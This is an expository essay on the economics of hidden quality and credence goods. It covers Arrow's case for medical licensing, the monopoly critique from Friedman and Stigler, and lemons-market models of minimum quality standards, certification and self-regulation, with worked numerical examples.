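# Hidden Quality, Credence Goods and the Economic Case for Licensing

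## What buyers can observe, and what rules can require

The economics of hidden quality deals with markets in which the seller knows more than the buyer about what is for sale or what the buyer needs. Medical treatment, car repair and legal advice are the usual examples. Much of the work is about whether the state should decide who may sell when buyers cannot judge quality themselves. Governments often do. Kleiner reports in *Stages of Occupational Regulation* (2013) that about 29 percent of American workers polled in 2008 said they needed a government licence to do their job. Whether buyers of AI systems face the same problem with safety is a newer question.

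Before paying, a driver whose brakes have begun to grind knows the noise, the garage's prices and perhaps what a neighbour thinks of the place. She doesn't know whether the car needs new brake shoes or a ten-minute adjustment, and the person who tells her will also sell her the repair. If the noise is gone afterwards, she knows that the garage did enough. She can't tell whether it did too much or, unless she looked, whether the mechanic fitted the shoes on the bill. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) starts from the everyday advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. The old part is good evidence that the mechanic replaced something. It is also evidence about whether the car needed a new one, but only to a customer who can read the wear on it, which takes some of the knowledge she would need to diagnose the fault herself.

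A year later, the buyer knows hardly more about whether she was treated properly. If a garage replaces brake shoes too early, the new ones work exactly as they would have if the old ones had been faulty, as Winand Emons points out in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (1997). Later trouble is weak evidence too. In another of Emons's examples, a wisdom tooth starts to hurt some time after a check-up. The dentist may have neglected it, or it may have been in perfect condition at the time.

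### Search, experience and credence goods

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when buyers learn their quality. Buyers can judge a search good before buying it, as when a shopper tries on clothes. They can judge an experience good, such as wine, only by using it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni 1973) added the credence good, a good whose quality, or fit to their needs, buyers cannot judge cheaply even after use. In the paper's well-known example, a surgeon removes a patient's appendix and she recovers, but she would feel the same whether the organ had been diseased or healthy.

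The word "cheaply" matters in that definition because the buyer could get the information with enough money or effort. The driver could pay a second mechanic to look at the old shoes, and the patient could ask for a pathologist's report. Sometimes the burden is prohibitive. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) mentions illnesses that a doctor can diagnose only by an invasive procedure, which few patients would undergo twice to get a second opinion.

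Delay also blurs the line between experience goods and credence goods. *A Patient Experience Course Syllabus*, a course outline on health care as a service, classifies most medical services as credence goods and gives the example of an implanted device whose efficacy may become clear only years after the operation. Such a device could also be called a very slow experience good. The delay matters more than the label, because a buyer who learns the truth after a decade has had no chance to switch providers in the meantime.

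The three categories also describe a good's individual attributes better than the good as a whole. *Evidence on information, access frictions, and experience in public healthcare use*, a field experiment in rural Bangladesh, treats the care that informal providers sell as both an experience good and a credence good. Patients can judge the waiting time and whether the provider listened and treated them with respect, but they cannot judge the prescription. A household that takes antibiotics for a viral illness may recover without learning whether the drug had any effect. A provider can therefore overprescribe and still keep patients loyal through the attributes they observe.

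### Two meanings of "credence good"

Economists have used the term "credence good" in two senses, and *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) traces both to Darby and Karni.

In the sense of "credence good" that fits repairs and medical treatment, the buyer does not know what she needs. Chiu and Karni note that she can tell afterwards whether the service was sufficient to solve her problem, but not whether it was necessary. This problem arises because the same seller usually diagnoses the fault and fixes it, which is cheaper than having different people do each.

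A wine drinker gets more from a better bottle, and at given prices he can tell which quality he prefers. The driver doesn't know how much repair her car needs, and she gains nothing from any work beyond that. Dulleck and Kerschbamer observe that if adjusting the motor would put the car back on the road, a whole new engine gives the customer no further benefit, and she doesn't even notice the difference.

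A car owner could watch the mechanic install every part and still be buying a credence good, because she may not know whether the car needed them. Whether she can see what the seller provided is a separate matter, which economists call verifiability. Often she can't. *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods* gives the examples of a patient who cannot distinguish a cheap drug infusion from an expensive one and a car owner who cannot see whether the mechanic repaired the broken part or replaced it. Verifiability protects buyers from being billed for work that nobody did, but not from being sold real work that they did not need.

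The other sense covers goods like organic food, or tuna from boats that spare dolphins. The buyer knows what she wants but can't observe whether she got it. She can't observe the benefit either, because the tuna tastes the same and she doesn't see what happens to the dolphins. Electricity from a low-emissions plant is perhaps the purest case, since it works the same as any other electricity. *Contesting fake news* (2025) calls these products "label credence goods", a name it takes from a 2020 survey by Balafoutas and Kerschbamer. A label credence good involves no diagnosis, so the seller has no chance to prescribe more than the buyer needs. Sellers typically cheat by substitution, such as selling ordinary tuna under the dolphin-friendly label.

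Dulleck and colleagues use the term "credence good" only for repairs and treatments, where the defining feature is that the buyer doesn't know what she needs. Other economists use it more broadly. When a text doesn't define the term, readers can look at its examples to see which meaning applies.

### Adverse selection and moral hazard

Hidden quality causes two main problems, known in the economics of insurance as adverse selection and moral hazard. Adverse selection means that good sellers, or good risks, leave a market because the other side cannot tell them from bad ones. The classic example is the used-car market in Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Buyers who can't tell a sound car from a bad one will offer the price of an average one, so the owner of a sound car may keep it. Moral hazard means that a party takes less care because the other side cannot observe what it does.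 A mechanic paid a fixed price per job may skip the test drive if the customer is in the waiting room and can't see.

Adverse selection concerns what the seller or product already is when the two sides meet, and moral hazard concerns what someone does afterwards. The needless brake shoes don't fit neatly under either. A garage could employ excellent mechanics who never skip a step and still sell new shoes to every customer whose brakes squeak, including those who don't need them. Chiu and Karni distinguish the 1973 problem from Akerlof's because Akerlof's buyers don't know a hidden characteristic of what is being sold, whereas Darby and Karni's customers can't assess what they need and must buy from the party that can.

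Svorny (1997), in *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation*, classifies such problems as agency costs, the losses that arise when one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) with different interests.

### From no rule to a licence

Public responses to hidden quality can be roughly ordered by how much they restrict sellers. Kenneth Arrow's 1963 article on medical care listed three options for the state: doing nothing, certification and licensing. Kleiner's scheme for occupations adds registration, and labelling rules are another of the less restrictive options.

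| Response | What the law forbids | What buyers can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| No special rule | Nothing beyond ordinary fraud and breach of contract | Only what brands, acquaintances and their own past purchases reveal |
| Disclosure | Selling without stating certain facts | Those facts |
| Registration | Practising without first filing a name, address and qualifications with an agency | Who the seller is and where to find them |
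| Certification | Claiming the certificate without having met the standard | Which sellers or products met the standard |
| Licensing | Selling without official permission | That every lawful seller satisfied the conditions for permission |

A trademark lets customers who liked a product find the same maker again. *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Private Sector* (2026) cites the argument that this encourages firms to keep their quality consistent. The argument concerns experience goods, which customers can judge after using them.

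Disclosure rules leave every product on sale but change the information buyers have. Teisl sees the debate over labelling as largely about how much information to give buyers so they can choose effectively, and in what form. A disclosure rule works only if the seller has the relevant facts and the buyer can use them. The garage could truthfully list every part it fitted, and the driver would still not know whether she needed them.

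Kleiner notes that an agency may require people who register to pay a fee or provide the equivalent of a surety bond, which guarantees money for customers with a valid claim, as well as fill in a form. Registration involves no examination, so being on the register is not evidence of skill.

Under certification, the government, or sometimes a private non-profit body, sets an examination and certifies those who pass, but anyone else may still do the same work. Car mechanics and chartered financial analysts in the United States are generally in this position. Products can also be certified, and for label credence goods it matters a great deal who the certifier is. The 2026 trademark article quotes Cathy Wessells's observation that consumers generally trust an independent third party more than the producer's own claims.

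Licensing removes the option of buying from anyone without a license. Kleiner cites a Council of State Governments estimate that in 2003 more than 800 occupations were licensed in at least one American state, and more than 1,100 were licensed, certified or registered. A licensing law has to define the work it covers, because it makes that work illegal for anyone without a license. The definition can matter a lot. For example, if a state's cosmetology board brings hair braiding under its control, only licensed cosmetologists or barbers may braid hair for money.

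What a buyer can infer from a licence depends on the rules behind it, which vary widely. An American medical licence does not confine its holder to a field, and Svorny remarks that no law stops an ophthalmologist from performing heart surgery. When a state tightens its requirements, it often exempts people already in practice, so two holders of the same licence may have met quite different standards. Some licences are only quotas, and a cap on numbers does not by itself indicate quality. Many American cities cap the number of taxis, and Belgium has limited its pharmacists according to population and the distance between pharmacies.

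### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Almost any rule has to measure something, and the choice of what to measure is largely independent of how strict the rule is. A state can require training for a license, and a private body can require a laboratory test for certification.

Input rules concern what goes into the service, mainly training. Some American states, for example, require everyone studying to become a funeral director to take classes in embalming. Entry conditions can also include an examination, a particular capital investment, or personal criteria such as age and the absence of a criminal record. An examination counts as an input rule because it tests the seller rather than the work a customer later receives. Rules on how practitioners conduct their business are closely related. Cox and Foster, in a paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, give restrictions on advertising as an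 example.

Output rules apply to the product or service itself, which is examined and cannot be sold if it falls below a minimum quality standard. These rules come closer to what the buyer cares about, provided that the tester can measure the right thing. Barzel illustrates the difficulty with oranges in *Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets*. An orange is easy to weigh accurately, but buyers want taste and juice, and the skin hides the pulp. A standard based on weight would be easy to enforce but would miss most of what people pay for.

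Outcome rules attach consequences to what happens after the sale. The chief example is liability, which in the literature on credence goods means a rule that the seller must provide enough to solve the buyer's problem. This is narrower than its everyday legal meaning, which covers many duties to pay for harm. A warranty gives the seller a similar incentive, and a licensing board can too if it disciplines practitioners for bad results.

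An outcome rule works only if somebody can observe the outcome and, if the case goes to court, prove it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer accept that a customer may know that the problem persists and still be unable to prove it. If the driver's brakes keep grinding, she can at least complain. If they stop grinding because the garage replaced brake shoes that were still sound, the outcome is good, and liability in the narrow sense gives her no claim. People who eat organic vegetables notice no difference to complain about, and testing a carrot may not show how the farmer grew it, so someone has to inspect the farm.

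## Arrow on trust and entry rules in medicine

Under the most complete outcome rule, patients would pay only for results. Arrow (1963), in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, worked out what such a rule would require and used its absence to explain why medicine has customs and restrictions, including licensing, that most trades lack. According to Savedoff's *Kenneth Arrow and the birth of health economics*, Arrow had not written about health before the Ford Foundation invited him to. He was known for his work, partly with Gérard Debreu, on when competitive markets produce good results.

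Arrow judged medicine against the conditions of a theorem from that field. Under the theorem, if a competitive equilibrium exists and everything that affects people's costs or satisfaction has a market price, then no other allocation could make everyone better off. Arrow looked for things in medicine that have no proper market and found two, information and protection against certain risks.

### The missing insurance

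People risk falling ill and, once ill, risk recovering slowly, partly or not at all. By Arrow's figures, insurance paid for between a fifth and a quarter of American medical spending, covering some of the first risk. Patients had no comparable insurance against treatment that fails.

Arrow gives no figures for the value of such cover, but a simple example illustrates the argument. Suppose an operation costs $1,000 and has an even chance of giving the patient a recovery worth $3,000 to her. Its average benefit is $1,500, so it is worth doing. A cautious patient may still refuse, because half the time she would end up ill and $1,000 poorer. Now suppose she pays $2,000 if the operation works and nothing if it fails. Her average payment is still $1,000, but she no longer risks paying for a failed operation. The surgeon may not want his income to depend on the outcome, so an insurer could pay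 his fee either way and spread the risk over thousands of patients.

An ideal insurance policy would also compensate the patient if she stayed ill after treatment. She would then have no reason to mind that the surgeon knows more than she does. If he used his knowledge badly, the policy would cover her loss, and the surgeon or the insurer would bear the cost.

Nobody sells this policy, largely because a bad result does not reveal whether anyone could have avoided it. A patient who is still in pain may have had bad luck or a careless surgeon, or may have ignored advice. If the insurer pays in every case, patients and surgeons have less reason to take care, a problem called moral hazard. Paying according to how much the treatment helped is also hard, because the insurer must know how the patient would have fared without it. In Darby and Karni's appendix case, the patient's recovery does not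 show this.

### Buying information

A patient without such insurance might try to learn enough to judge her doctor. Arrow doubted that she could tell what that knowledge was worth. He argued that a buyer who knew enough to measure the value of a piece of information would already have it.

Taken literally, this claim goes too far. A patient can work out beforehand what a blood test is worth to her if she knows the possible results, how likely each one is and what she would do about it. But patients seldom know those things about their own illness, which is partly why they see a doctor. Skilled care consists largely of information, so the same difficulty applies to most of what they buy.

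Patients can't learn much from experience, because they have few severe illnesses. A second opinion gives some protection, as the economist Francis Bator pointed out to Arrow, but it costs money, and the patient has to trust the second doctor too.

### Trust, delegation and entry rules

Arrow argued that patients have social arrangements in place of ideal insurance. A patient can't fully check her care, so she relies on the doctor's recognised duty to do his best for her. Doctors have to look as though they honour that duty, and Arrow explained several customs of the time as signals that they did. Doctors hardly advertised, avoided open price competition and treated the poorest patients free, and only about 3 percent of hospital beds were in for-profit hospitals.

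The patient also doesn't know enough to decide on treatment, referral or a hospital stay, so she leaves those decisions to the doctor. His safest course is then to give whatever people regard as the best treatment of the day. If he offers something cheaper to save her money, he risks looking as if he had let her down. Even an honest doctor may therefore lean towards expensive care.

Entry requirements address the more general doubt about what medical treatment will achieve. They are meant to reduce the patient's uncertainty about quality by keeping out people without the required training.

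Arrow generalised from medicine to other markets. He proposed that where a market falls short of the optimum, society will to some extent recognise the gap, and institutions outside the market will arise to bridge it. Savedoff calls this conjecture controversial. He adds that a theory built on it would have to explain when groups with different interests manage to agree on arrangements that may restrain them, which Arrow did not do.

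Differences between countries are also hard to explain with the conjecture. Nintil's *Kenneth Arrow on the welfare economics of medical care, a critical assessment*, a blog post, uses OECD data from 2015 to show that most private hospitals are run for profit in every country covered except the United States, Korea and Luxembourg. Patients face uncertainty in all of these countries. A defender of Arrow could reply that different societies fill the same gap in different ways, but then the conjecture does little to predict which institution will fill it.

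### Three options and two tests

Arrow's three options for the state were licensing, certification and doing nothing. His examples of certification were the grading of canned goods and the examinations that private boards set for medical specialists. He proposed deciding among the three options by considering how hard consumers find it to choose unaided and how serious the consequences of a mistake are.

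Haircuts pass both tests, since customers can see the result and hair grows back, but surgery fails both. Arrow wrote that the general consensus was that doing nothing would be intolerable in medicine, and that nobody seemed to have discussed certification seriously. Nintil rightly points out that the first remark reports public opinion, not Arrow's own view.

The tests are better at showing that buyers need help than at showing which kind. Milton Friedman, the best-known critic of licensing, argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that if patients are too ignorant to pick a good doctor, a certificate gives them the information they lack, and those who still prefer an uncertified practitioner can't complain that nobody told them. A case for licensing therefore has to show something more, for example that many patients would misunderstand the certificate or never see it. Friedman accepted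 that harm to third parties could justify licensing, as when an incompetent physician lets an epidemic loose, but he still concluded that medicine should not require a licence.

Arrow also suggested the possibility of graded licensing, which would let a person perform some medical activities but not others. He thought the all-or-none medical licence could be criticised as too lax for complicated specialist work and too strict for minor skills. Svorny's example of an ophthalmologist who is free to operate on hearts shows the laxity, and a rule barring a trained technician from giving injections would show the strictness. Food regulation is already graded, since the state can ban a product or allow it only for animals. Arrow warned that graded licences might be much harder to enforce, because an inspector would have to check both whether each practitioner has a licence and what work he does.

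Even a well-designed entry rule checks doctors' abilities only when they enter the profession. In a footnote, Arrow credits the economist Reuben Kessel with observing that licensing rules guarantee training but not continued good performance as medical technology changes. For example, a doctor licensed in 1930 would not have had to show that he could use penicillin.

### The monopoly explanation

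Limits on entry also raise the incomes of people already in the profession, and several economists thought this explained licensing better than patients' needs did. The early evidence came from *Incomes in the Five Professions* (Friedman and Kuznets, 1945), which compared American physicians with dentists.

Physicians earned about 32 percent more on average. Part of that gap made up for three extra years of training. At 4 percent interest, income that arrives three years later must be about 12.5 percent higher to be worth the same, since 1.04³ ≈ 1.125. Including fees and a shorter working life raised the figure to about 17 percent. Friedman and Kuznets believed that most students would prefer medicine even at equal pay, so they treated 17 percent as the most that free choice of profession could explain. They attributed the rest, about half of the gap, to the greater difficulty of getting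 into medicine.

Friedman and Kuznets did not claim to know why entry was harder. Talent or training places might have been scarce, or the profession might have been deliberately limiting its numbers. They doubted that scarce talent fully explained the difficulty, because medical schools accepted previously rejected applicants almost as often as new ones (54.4 percent against 56.4 percent in 1928). Arrow called their calculations tenuous, and they do rest on many assumptions. At most, they measure a barrier to entry without showing the motive for it.

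By 1962 Friedman was more willing to explain the barrier. Almost every state required doctors to have graduated from an approved medical school, and the list of approved schools was in practice that of the American Medical Association (AMA), the doctors' professional body. He reports that during the Depression an AMA council wrote to the schools, saying they were admitting more students than they could properly train, and that every school cut its intake within a year or two. Friedman thought many doctors sincerely believed they were defending standards, and he did not accuse them of plotting to raise their incomes.

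*Price Discrimination in Medicine* (Kessel, 1958) examined the practice of charging richer patients more for the same service. Competition among doctors should have ended this practice, and economists had long treated it as monopoly behaviour. Arrow was not convinced. A monopolist raises its price until any further rise would drive away enough customers to reduce revenue. Arrow thought demand for medical care almost surely responded too weakly to price for doctors to have reached that point. If so, they were charging less than a profit-maximising monopoly would. This counts against the existence of a cartel that sought only profit, though a cartel that worried about public opinion might also have kept its prices below that level.

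Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, extended the monopoly view to regulation in general. He argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and it operates mainly for their benefit. He also argued that every occupation with enough political power will try to control entry. In his theory, industries and occupations seldom ask for cash because newcomers would enter to share a subsidy, whereas a limit on entry keeps them out.

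Arrow had already answered a version of this argument. He wrote that existing physicians no doubt liked restrictions, but that the public pressure needed to obtain them must have had deeper causes. His reply assumes that restrictions need public pressure, whereas Friedman and Stigler thought public inattention was enough. A barber thinks about the rules of barbering every day, while his customers spend little on haircuts and won't travel to the state capital to testify about the rules. Arrow's reply is therefore weak for barbering. It is stronger for medicine, where Friedman himself suspected that most people wanted licensing, though they may want it partly because they have never known anything else.

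### Evidence that could separate the two accounts

High incomes and a shortage of doctors can't show which account is right. Noether (1984), in *The Effect of Government Policy Changes on the Supply of Physicians*, notes that both accounts imply that the AMA had the power to restrict supply. They differ over what it used that power for. Evidence about who asked for the rules, what the rules required and who had to follow them is more useful.

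Rottenberg (1962), in *The Economics of Occupational Licensing*, found that requests for new or stricter licensing laws almost always came from practitioners, not consumers. This fits the monopoly account but doesn't prove it, since practitioners may also know best how bad their worst colleagues are.

The content of the rules is harder to defend. If the aim is quality, each requirement should have some connection with competence. Friedman could see no such connection for citizenship, yet the AMA council recommended it to various states as a condition for practising medicine. Noether reports that in 1950, 15 states refused to license any foreign-trained doctor and another 18 required citizenship. States that doubted foreign training could have examined those doctors instead.

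A concern for quality should also apply to people already in the trade, but Rottenberg observes that the usual exemption for them leaves only newcomers to bear the new costs. From 1909, Illinois required new barbers to train and pass an examination. It added a minimum of eight grades of school in 1927, compulsory barber school in 1929, and further conditions in 1937, 1939, 1947 and 1951. Each increase protected those who had entered on easier terms. Exemptions may be politically necessary to pass a useful reform, but that explanation is less convincing after several rounds, and it doesn't explain why boards so rarely re-examine anyone.

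Another test is to compare occupations. If Arrow is right, licences should be concentrated where buyers choose badly and mistakes are grave. Rottenberg expected restrictive licensing to be more common where customers keep buying despite higher prices, because incumbents gain most there. Medicine fits both predictions, so it is a poor test. Friedman's list of licensed trades, which includes egg graders, yacht salesmen and dealers in scrap tobacco, is more informative and favours the monopoly account. The economist Sam Peltzman later took a similar view of licensing. In a passage reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he wrote that Stigler's theory fitted occupational licences and trucking, but fitted other kinds of regulation, such as environmental rules, less well.

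Both accounts can be true of the same licence. Patients' fear of quacks may explain why a legislature agrees to license doctors, and doctors' interests may explain the details of the law.

### Needing an institution and having a good one

Even if Arrow is right that licensing arose because patients needed assurance, it could still serve them badly. Arrow himself said that such institutions do not always bring society closer to the optimum, and that the noncompetitive behaviour they produce is itself a source of inefficiency. The economist Hayne Leland later showed in a formal model that a profession that sets its own standard may set it too high.

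Friedman objected that if entry rules improve the average doctor but reduce the number of doctors, some people will get no doctor or will turn to someone with no training. He wrote that judging the rules only by the care licensed doctors give is like judging a treatment only by its survivors. Finding out whether the gain outweighs the loss requires measurement, which Arrow did not attempt.

Arrow's account of trust allows for an institution that reassures patients without helping them. He remarks in a footnote that at some time in the past physicians may not have known much more than their patients, and that behaviour in the market depends on what both sides believe. Those patients also wanted assurance, and a licence could have given it to them without improving their treatment.

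## From the lemons market to a minimum quality standard

Arrow argued that buyers need assurance about quality, but he did not calculate how much a market loses without it. Akerlof did, using a model of a used-car market in which every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, but none is sold. A small addition to the model shows how much of this loss a minimum quality standard could recover, and why sellers might want the standard to be too strict.

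### How the market unravels

Owners have N cars whose quality x is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so each sale creates a gain of 0.5x. Average quality is 1. If everyone can see quality and buyers have enough money, every car is sold and the total gain is N/2.

Now suppose that only the owners know the quality. Buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at one price, p. Owners accept p only if their car is worth no more than that to them. For any price up to 2, the cars on offer range in quality from 0 to p, with an average of p/2. A car of average quality is worth 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer, which is less than the price.

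At a price of 1, for example, buyers expect a car worth 0.75 to them. If the price drops to 0.75, owners who value their cars at between 0.75 and 1 withdraw, and the remaining cars are worth only about 0.56 to a buyer on average. Each further cut drives out the best cars still on offer. Raising the price doesn't help, because even above 2, when every owner wants to sell, the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer.

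Buyers stay away from this market because they correctly infer low quality from an owner's willingness to sell. The problem is that owners know more than buyers. Akerlof points out that trade goes ahead if both sides have the same estimate of each car's quality. If owners knew as little as buyers, they would value every car at 1, buyers would value it at 1.5, and all the cars would sell.

Akerlof used this result to measure the cost of dishonesty. He counted the honest business that disappears because buyers fear being cheated, as well as what cheated customers lose. In the model, this lost business is the whole cost, half a unit per car, because no customer buys anything.

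Akerlof thought the same process could explain why older Americans found it hard to buy medical insurance. If an insurer raises its premium to cover the costs of older customers, the healthiest of them drop out, and the average customer becomes sicker. In a 1956 survey, 63 percent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31 percent of those over 65. The survey fits his explanation but doesn't establish it. Most insured Americans had group policies, which Akerlof notes favoured people healthy enough to hold a job, so many of the over-65s may have lost their cover when they retired.

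Economists have found it easier to model adverse selection than to find evidence of it. Creane and Jeitschko (2009) ask why many studies have found none, direct or indirect.

One possible reason is that markets have ways to prevent the collapse. Akerlof lists guarantees, which shift the risk of a bad product to the seller, and brand names, which customers can punish by buying something else next time. Chain restaurants work like brands for travellers. In the United States they are mostly found along highways between cities, because local people already know where they like to eat. A merchant who can recognise a good car and vouch for it can earn up to the difference between what the buyer would pay and what the owner would accept. Akerlof also lists the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers. He warned that such institutions can concentrate power, which can have its own ill effects.

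### Adding a minimum standard

Akerlof's model has no licence or minimum standard. The following extension is an illustration and comes from none of the papers discussed here. Suppose the state bans the sale of any car with quality below L, an inspector can enforce the ban at no cost, and buyers have ample income.

At a price p, the cars on offer now range in quality from L to p. Their average quality is (L + p)/2, which is worth 0.75(L + p) to a buyer. Buyers bid the price up until it equals that value, so p = 0.75(L + p), which gives p = 3L. If L is 1/3, the price is 1 and the cars between 1/3 and 1 trade. Owners of better cars still keep them, because the price is too low. When L reaches 2/3, the price reaches 2 and every car that meets the standard trades. Raising L further only removes cars from the market.

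If the best car traded has quality u, the gain averaged over all cars, including those that don't trade, is (u² − L²)/8. For L up to 2/3, u is 3L and the gain is L². Above 2/3, u is 2 and the gain is 0.5 − L²/8.

| Standard L | Cars that trade | Price | Gain per car in the whole stock | Gain per remaining seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 0 | None |
| 1/3 | 1/3 to 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
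| 2/3 | 2/3 to 2 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 2.25 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 to 2 | 2.63 | 0.22 | 0.875 |

The best standard is L = 2/3, which recovers 0.44 of the possible gain of 0.5. It bans a third of the cars, but these are the ones whose sale would produce the smallest gains. Raising the standard to L = 1 also keeps some worthwhile cars off the market, and the total gain falls to 0.375.

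In the last column, by contrast, the gain per remaining seller is (L + 2)/4 when L is above 2/3, so it keeps rising as the standard gets stricter. Sellers receive the entire gain because buyers with ample income compete until the price equals the expected value of a car. The owner of a car of quality 1.5 gains 0.5 by selling it when L is 2/3. If L rises to 1.5, the price rises to 2.63 and the same owner gains 1.13. Each owner would therefore like the standard to exclude every car worse than their own.

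Suppose L is 2/3 and the owners of the better half of the lawful cars, those with quality above 4/3, get the standard raised to 4/3. The price rises from 2 to 2.5, so each of them gains 0.5. The owners of the other half can no longer sell and lose an average of 1 each. The winners can get this result just by arguing for higher quality, without fixing prices or limiting their own sales.

An inspector who can tell whether a car reaches L could instead certify the cars that do and leave the rest on sale. In this example, a single certificate has the same effect as a ban, because buyers know that uncertified cars are worse than L and the uncertified market unravels as the original one did. Two grades of certificate do better. If the inspector gives one grade to cars above 2/3 and another to cars between 2/9 and 2/3, both groups trade and the gain rises from 0.44 to 0.49. A ban at 2/3 would keep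 the second group off the market. The comparison assumes that buyers notice and understand the certificates, as does Friedman's case for certifying doctors.

### Leland's general model

Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) showed that quality deteriorates in hidden-quality markets in general. It found that a minimum standard can raise welfare, the combined gains of buyers and sellers, though it is not usually the ideal remedy.

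The blog Healthcare Economist sets out a version of the model with doctors as the sellers. Each doctor supplies one unit of service at a fixed quality q, which is spread evenly across doctors from 0 to 1. A doctor of quality q will work only for at least R(q), the value of the doctor's best alternative. R(q) rises with quality because better doctors have better alternatives. Patients know only the average quality, so all doctors charge the same price p, which rises with average quality and falls with the number of units supplied. Leland assumes that repeat dealings, certification, labels and guarantees would all cost too much to solve the problem.

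If the best doctor in the market has quality q*, everyone below q* works too. The quantity is then q* and the average quality is q*/2. The best doctor must be only just willing to work at the going price, so in equilibrium

R(q*) = p(q*/2, q*).

The car market is the special case in which sellers require exactly x and buyers pay 1.5 times the average quality, however many cars are on offer. The only solution is zero, so the market collapses. If demand is less extreme, the market survives but the best doctors stay out.

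The market undersupplies quality because a good doctor who joins raises the average quality patients can expect but isn't paid for doing so. Suppose there are 99 doctors with an average quality score of 50, and a newcomer scores 100. The average rises to 50.5. If patients value each point at $2, the other doctors' 99 patients together expect to gain $99, but the newcomer receives only the common price. She may choose other work even though her joining would be worth far more than it would cost her.

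A minimum standard L changes the equilibrium condition to

R(q*) = p((L + q*)/2, q* − L).

A minimum quality standard raises average quality and reduces the number of doctors. Both effects raise the price, and the higher price attracts better doctors. But the standard also eliminates treatments that patients valued at more than the excluded doctors' costs.

The welfare effect of a small increase in L follows from the model. Let V be what all patients together would pay for one more unit of average quality, and let s be the amount by which q* rises for each unit of L. The effect is then

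½(1 + s)V − (p − R(L)).

The first term is the value of the better average. The second is the loss on the treatment that the rule has just forbidden.

This helps to explain why, in Healthcare Economist's summary, a licence does the most good under three conditions. The first is that patients are sensitive to differences in quality, which makes V large. The second is that extra quality is cheap to provide, so that a modest rise in price brings in many better doctors and s is large. The third is that demand responds little to price, because a cut in the number of doctors then pushes the price up further and attracts more of the better ones. According to the blog, medicine probably meets the conditions on demand, but good doctors are expensive.

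Healthcare Economist also says that when quality is completely hidden, some standard always helps, even if only a low one. That can't be true in general. If patients hardly cared about quality, V would be close to zero, and banning the worst doctor would eliminate a worthwhile treatment for almost no benefit. In his abstract, Leland claims only that standards increase welfare "in a number of cases".

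In Leland's model, a stricter standard raises the price partly by reducing the number of sellers, whereas in the car example it did so only by raising average quality. A profession that sets its own standard counts this extra increase as a gain, although patients pay for it. It has no financial reason to count the losses of patients who go without treatment or of the people it excludes, so Leland concludes that it is likely to set the standard too high. The monopoly explanation of licensing makes the same prediction, but in Leland's model a standard can do good and still be too strict.

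### When the best sellers have the lowest costs

The argument so far relies on good sellers having better alternatives, so that they are the first to leave when the price falls. Sometimes poor sellers leave first instead. A good plumber may finish in one hour a job that takes a poor plumber three. If both could earn $50 an hour elsewhere, the job costs the good plumber $50 in lost earnings and the poor one $150. When the price drops from $160 to $100, the poor plumber leaves, so average quality rises and the market doesn't unravel.

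Metzger examined this possibility in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. He agreed with Leland that lemons markets are a general phenomenon and that a standard may or may not be desirable. But where opportunity costs fall as quality rises, Metzger rejected Leland's conclusions that quality will generally be undersupplied, output always oversupplied and licensing always desirable. Metzger also found that requiring education may or may not be desirable, even when education helps to reveal who has natural ability.

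The disagreement is therefore about how ability at the job relates to earnings elsewhere. In principle, a government could find out by looking at who leaves an occupation when its pay falls. The lemons argument applies if the best practitioners leave first, but if the worst do, customers' inability to judge quality is a much weaker reason for a licence.

### Who can measure quality

Leland's standard also requires someone who can tell whether a seller meets it. Chambers and Weiss (1990), in *Minimum Quality Standards and Asymmetric Information*, assume there is no such person. Their example is oranges, which people must eat to judge, so neither a government agency nor a court can verify their quality. Each grower produces one quality, and better oranges cost more to grow.

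The state in their model can only ask growers how good their oranges are and then assign each of them an output and a payment. Growers of poor oranges have lower costs, so they would be tempted to claim the payment meant for growers of good ones. Growers will report truthfully only if the scheme never assigns a larger output to a grower of better oranges. Growers whose oranges cost more to produce prefer to sell fewer at a higher price, while those with lower costs earn more by selling a larger number at a lower price.

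A minimum standard would set the output of the worst growers to zero. Since better growers can't be assigned more output than worse ones, they would have to produce nothing too. Chambers and Weiss conclude that a minimum standard is never part of the best feasible policy, unless that policy is to sell no oranges at all. This holds even if some oranges cost more to grow than they are worth to anyone.

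The result is consistent with Leland's finding that a standard can improve on an unregulated market, because Leland assumes the standard is enforceable. The result matters most for goods whose important qualities inspectors can't measure. Where inspectors can measure something close to what buyers want, the state does better to rely on those measurements than to ask the growers.

Other sellers may know more about a firm's quality than any inspector does. Gehrig and Jost (1995), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation*, asked when sellers would use that knowledge to police one another. In their model, each island has a single firm, which chooses its quality once and then sells in two periods. Customers discover the quality after their first purchase. Between the periods, a fraction λ of customers move to another island, where they know nothing about the local firm.

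Without regulation, the firm chooses too low a quality. First-period customers can't see the quality of what they are buying, so only the customers who stay for a second period reward good quality. Even if nobody moves away, the firm provides only half the quality it would choose if customers could see it. Quality falls as more people move away, and reaches the minimum if everyone does.

The firms can do better by forming a club that requires every member to provide the quality that informed customers would have bought. Members check one another before sales begin and expel cheats, because a cheated customer who moves will distrust the next club member too. In the model, the club holds together only if λ(1 + λ) is large enough relative to the number of members times the cost of checking each one. A club that can only just survive when 20 percent of customers move would need about 35 percent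 to move if it had twice as many members, because each member would lose less from any one cheat.

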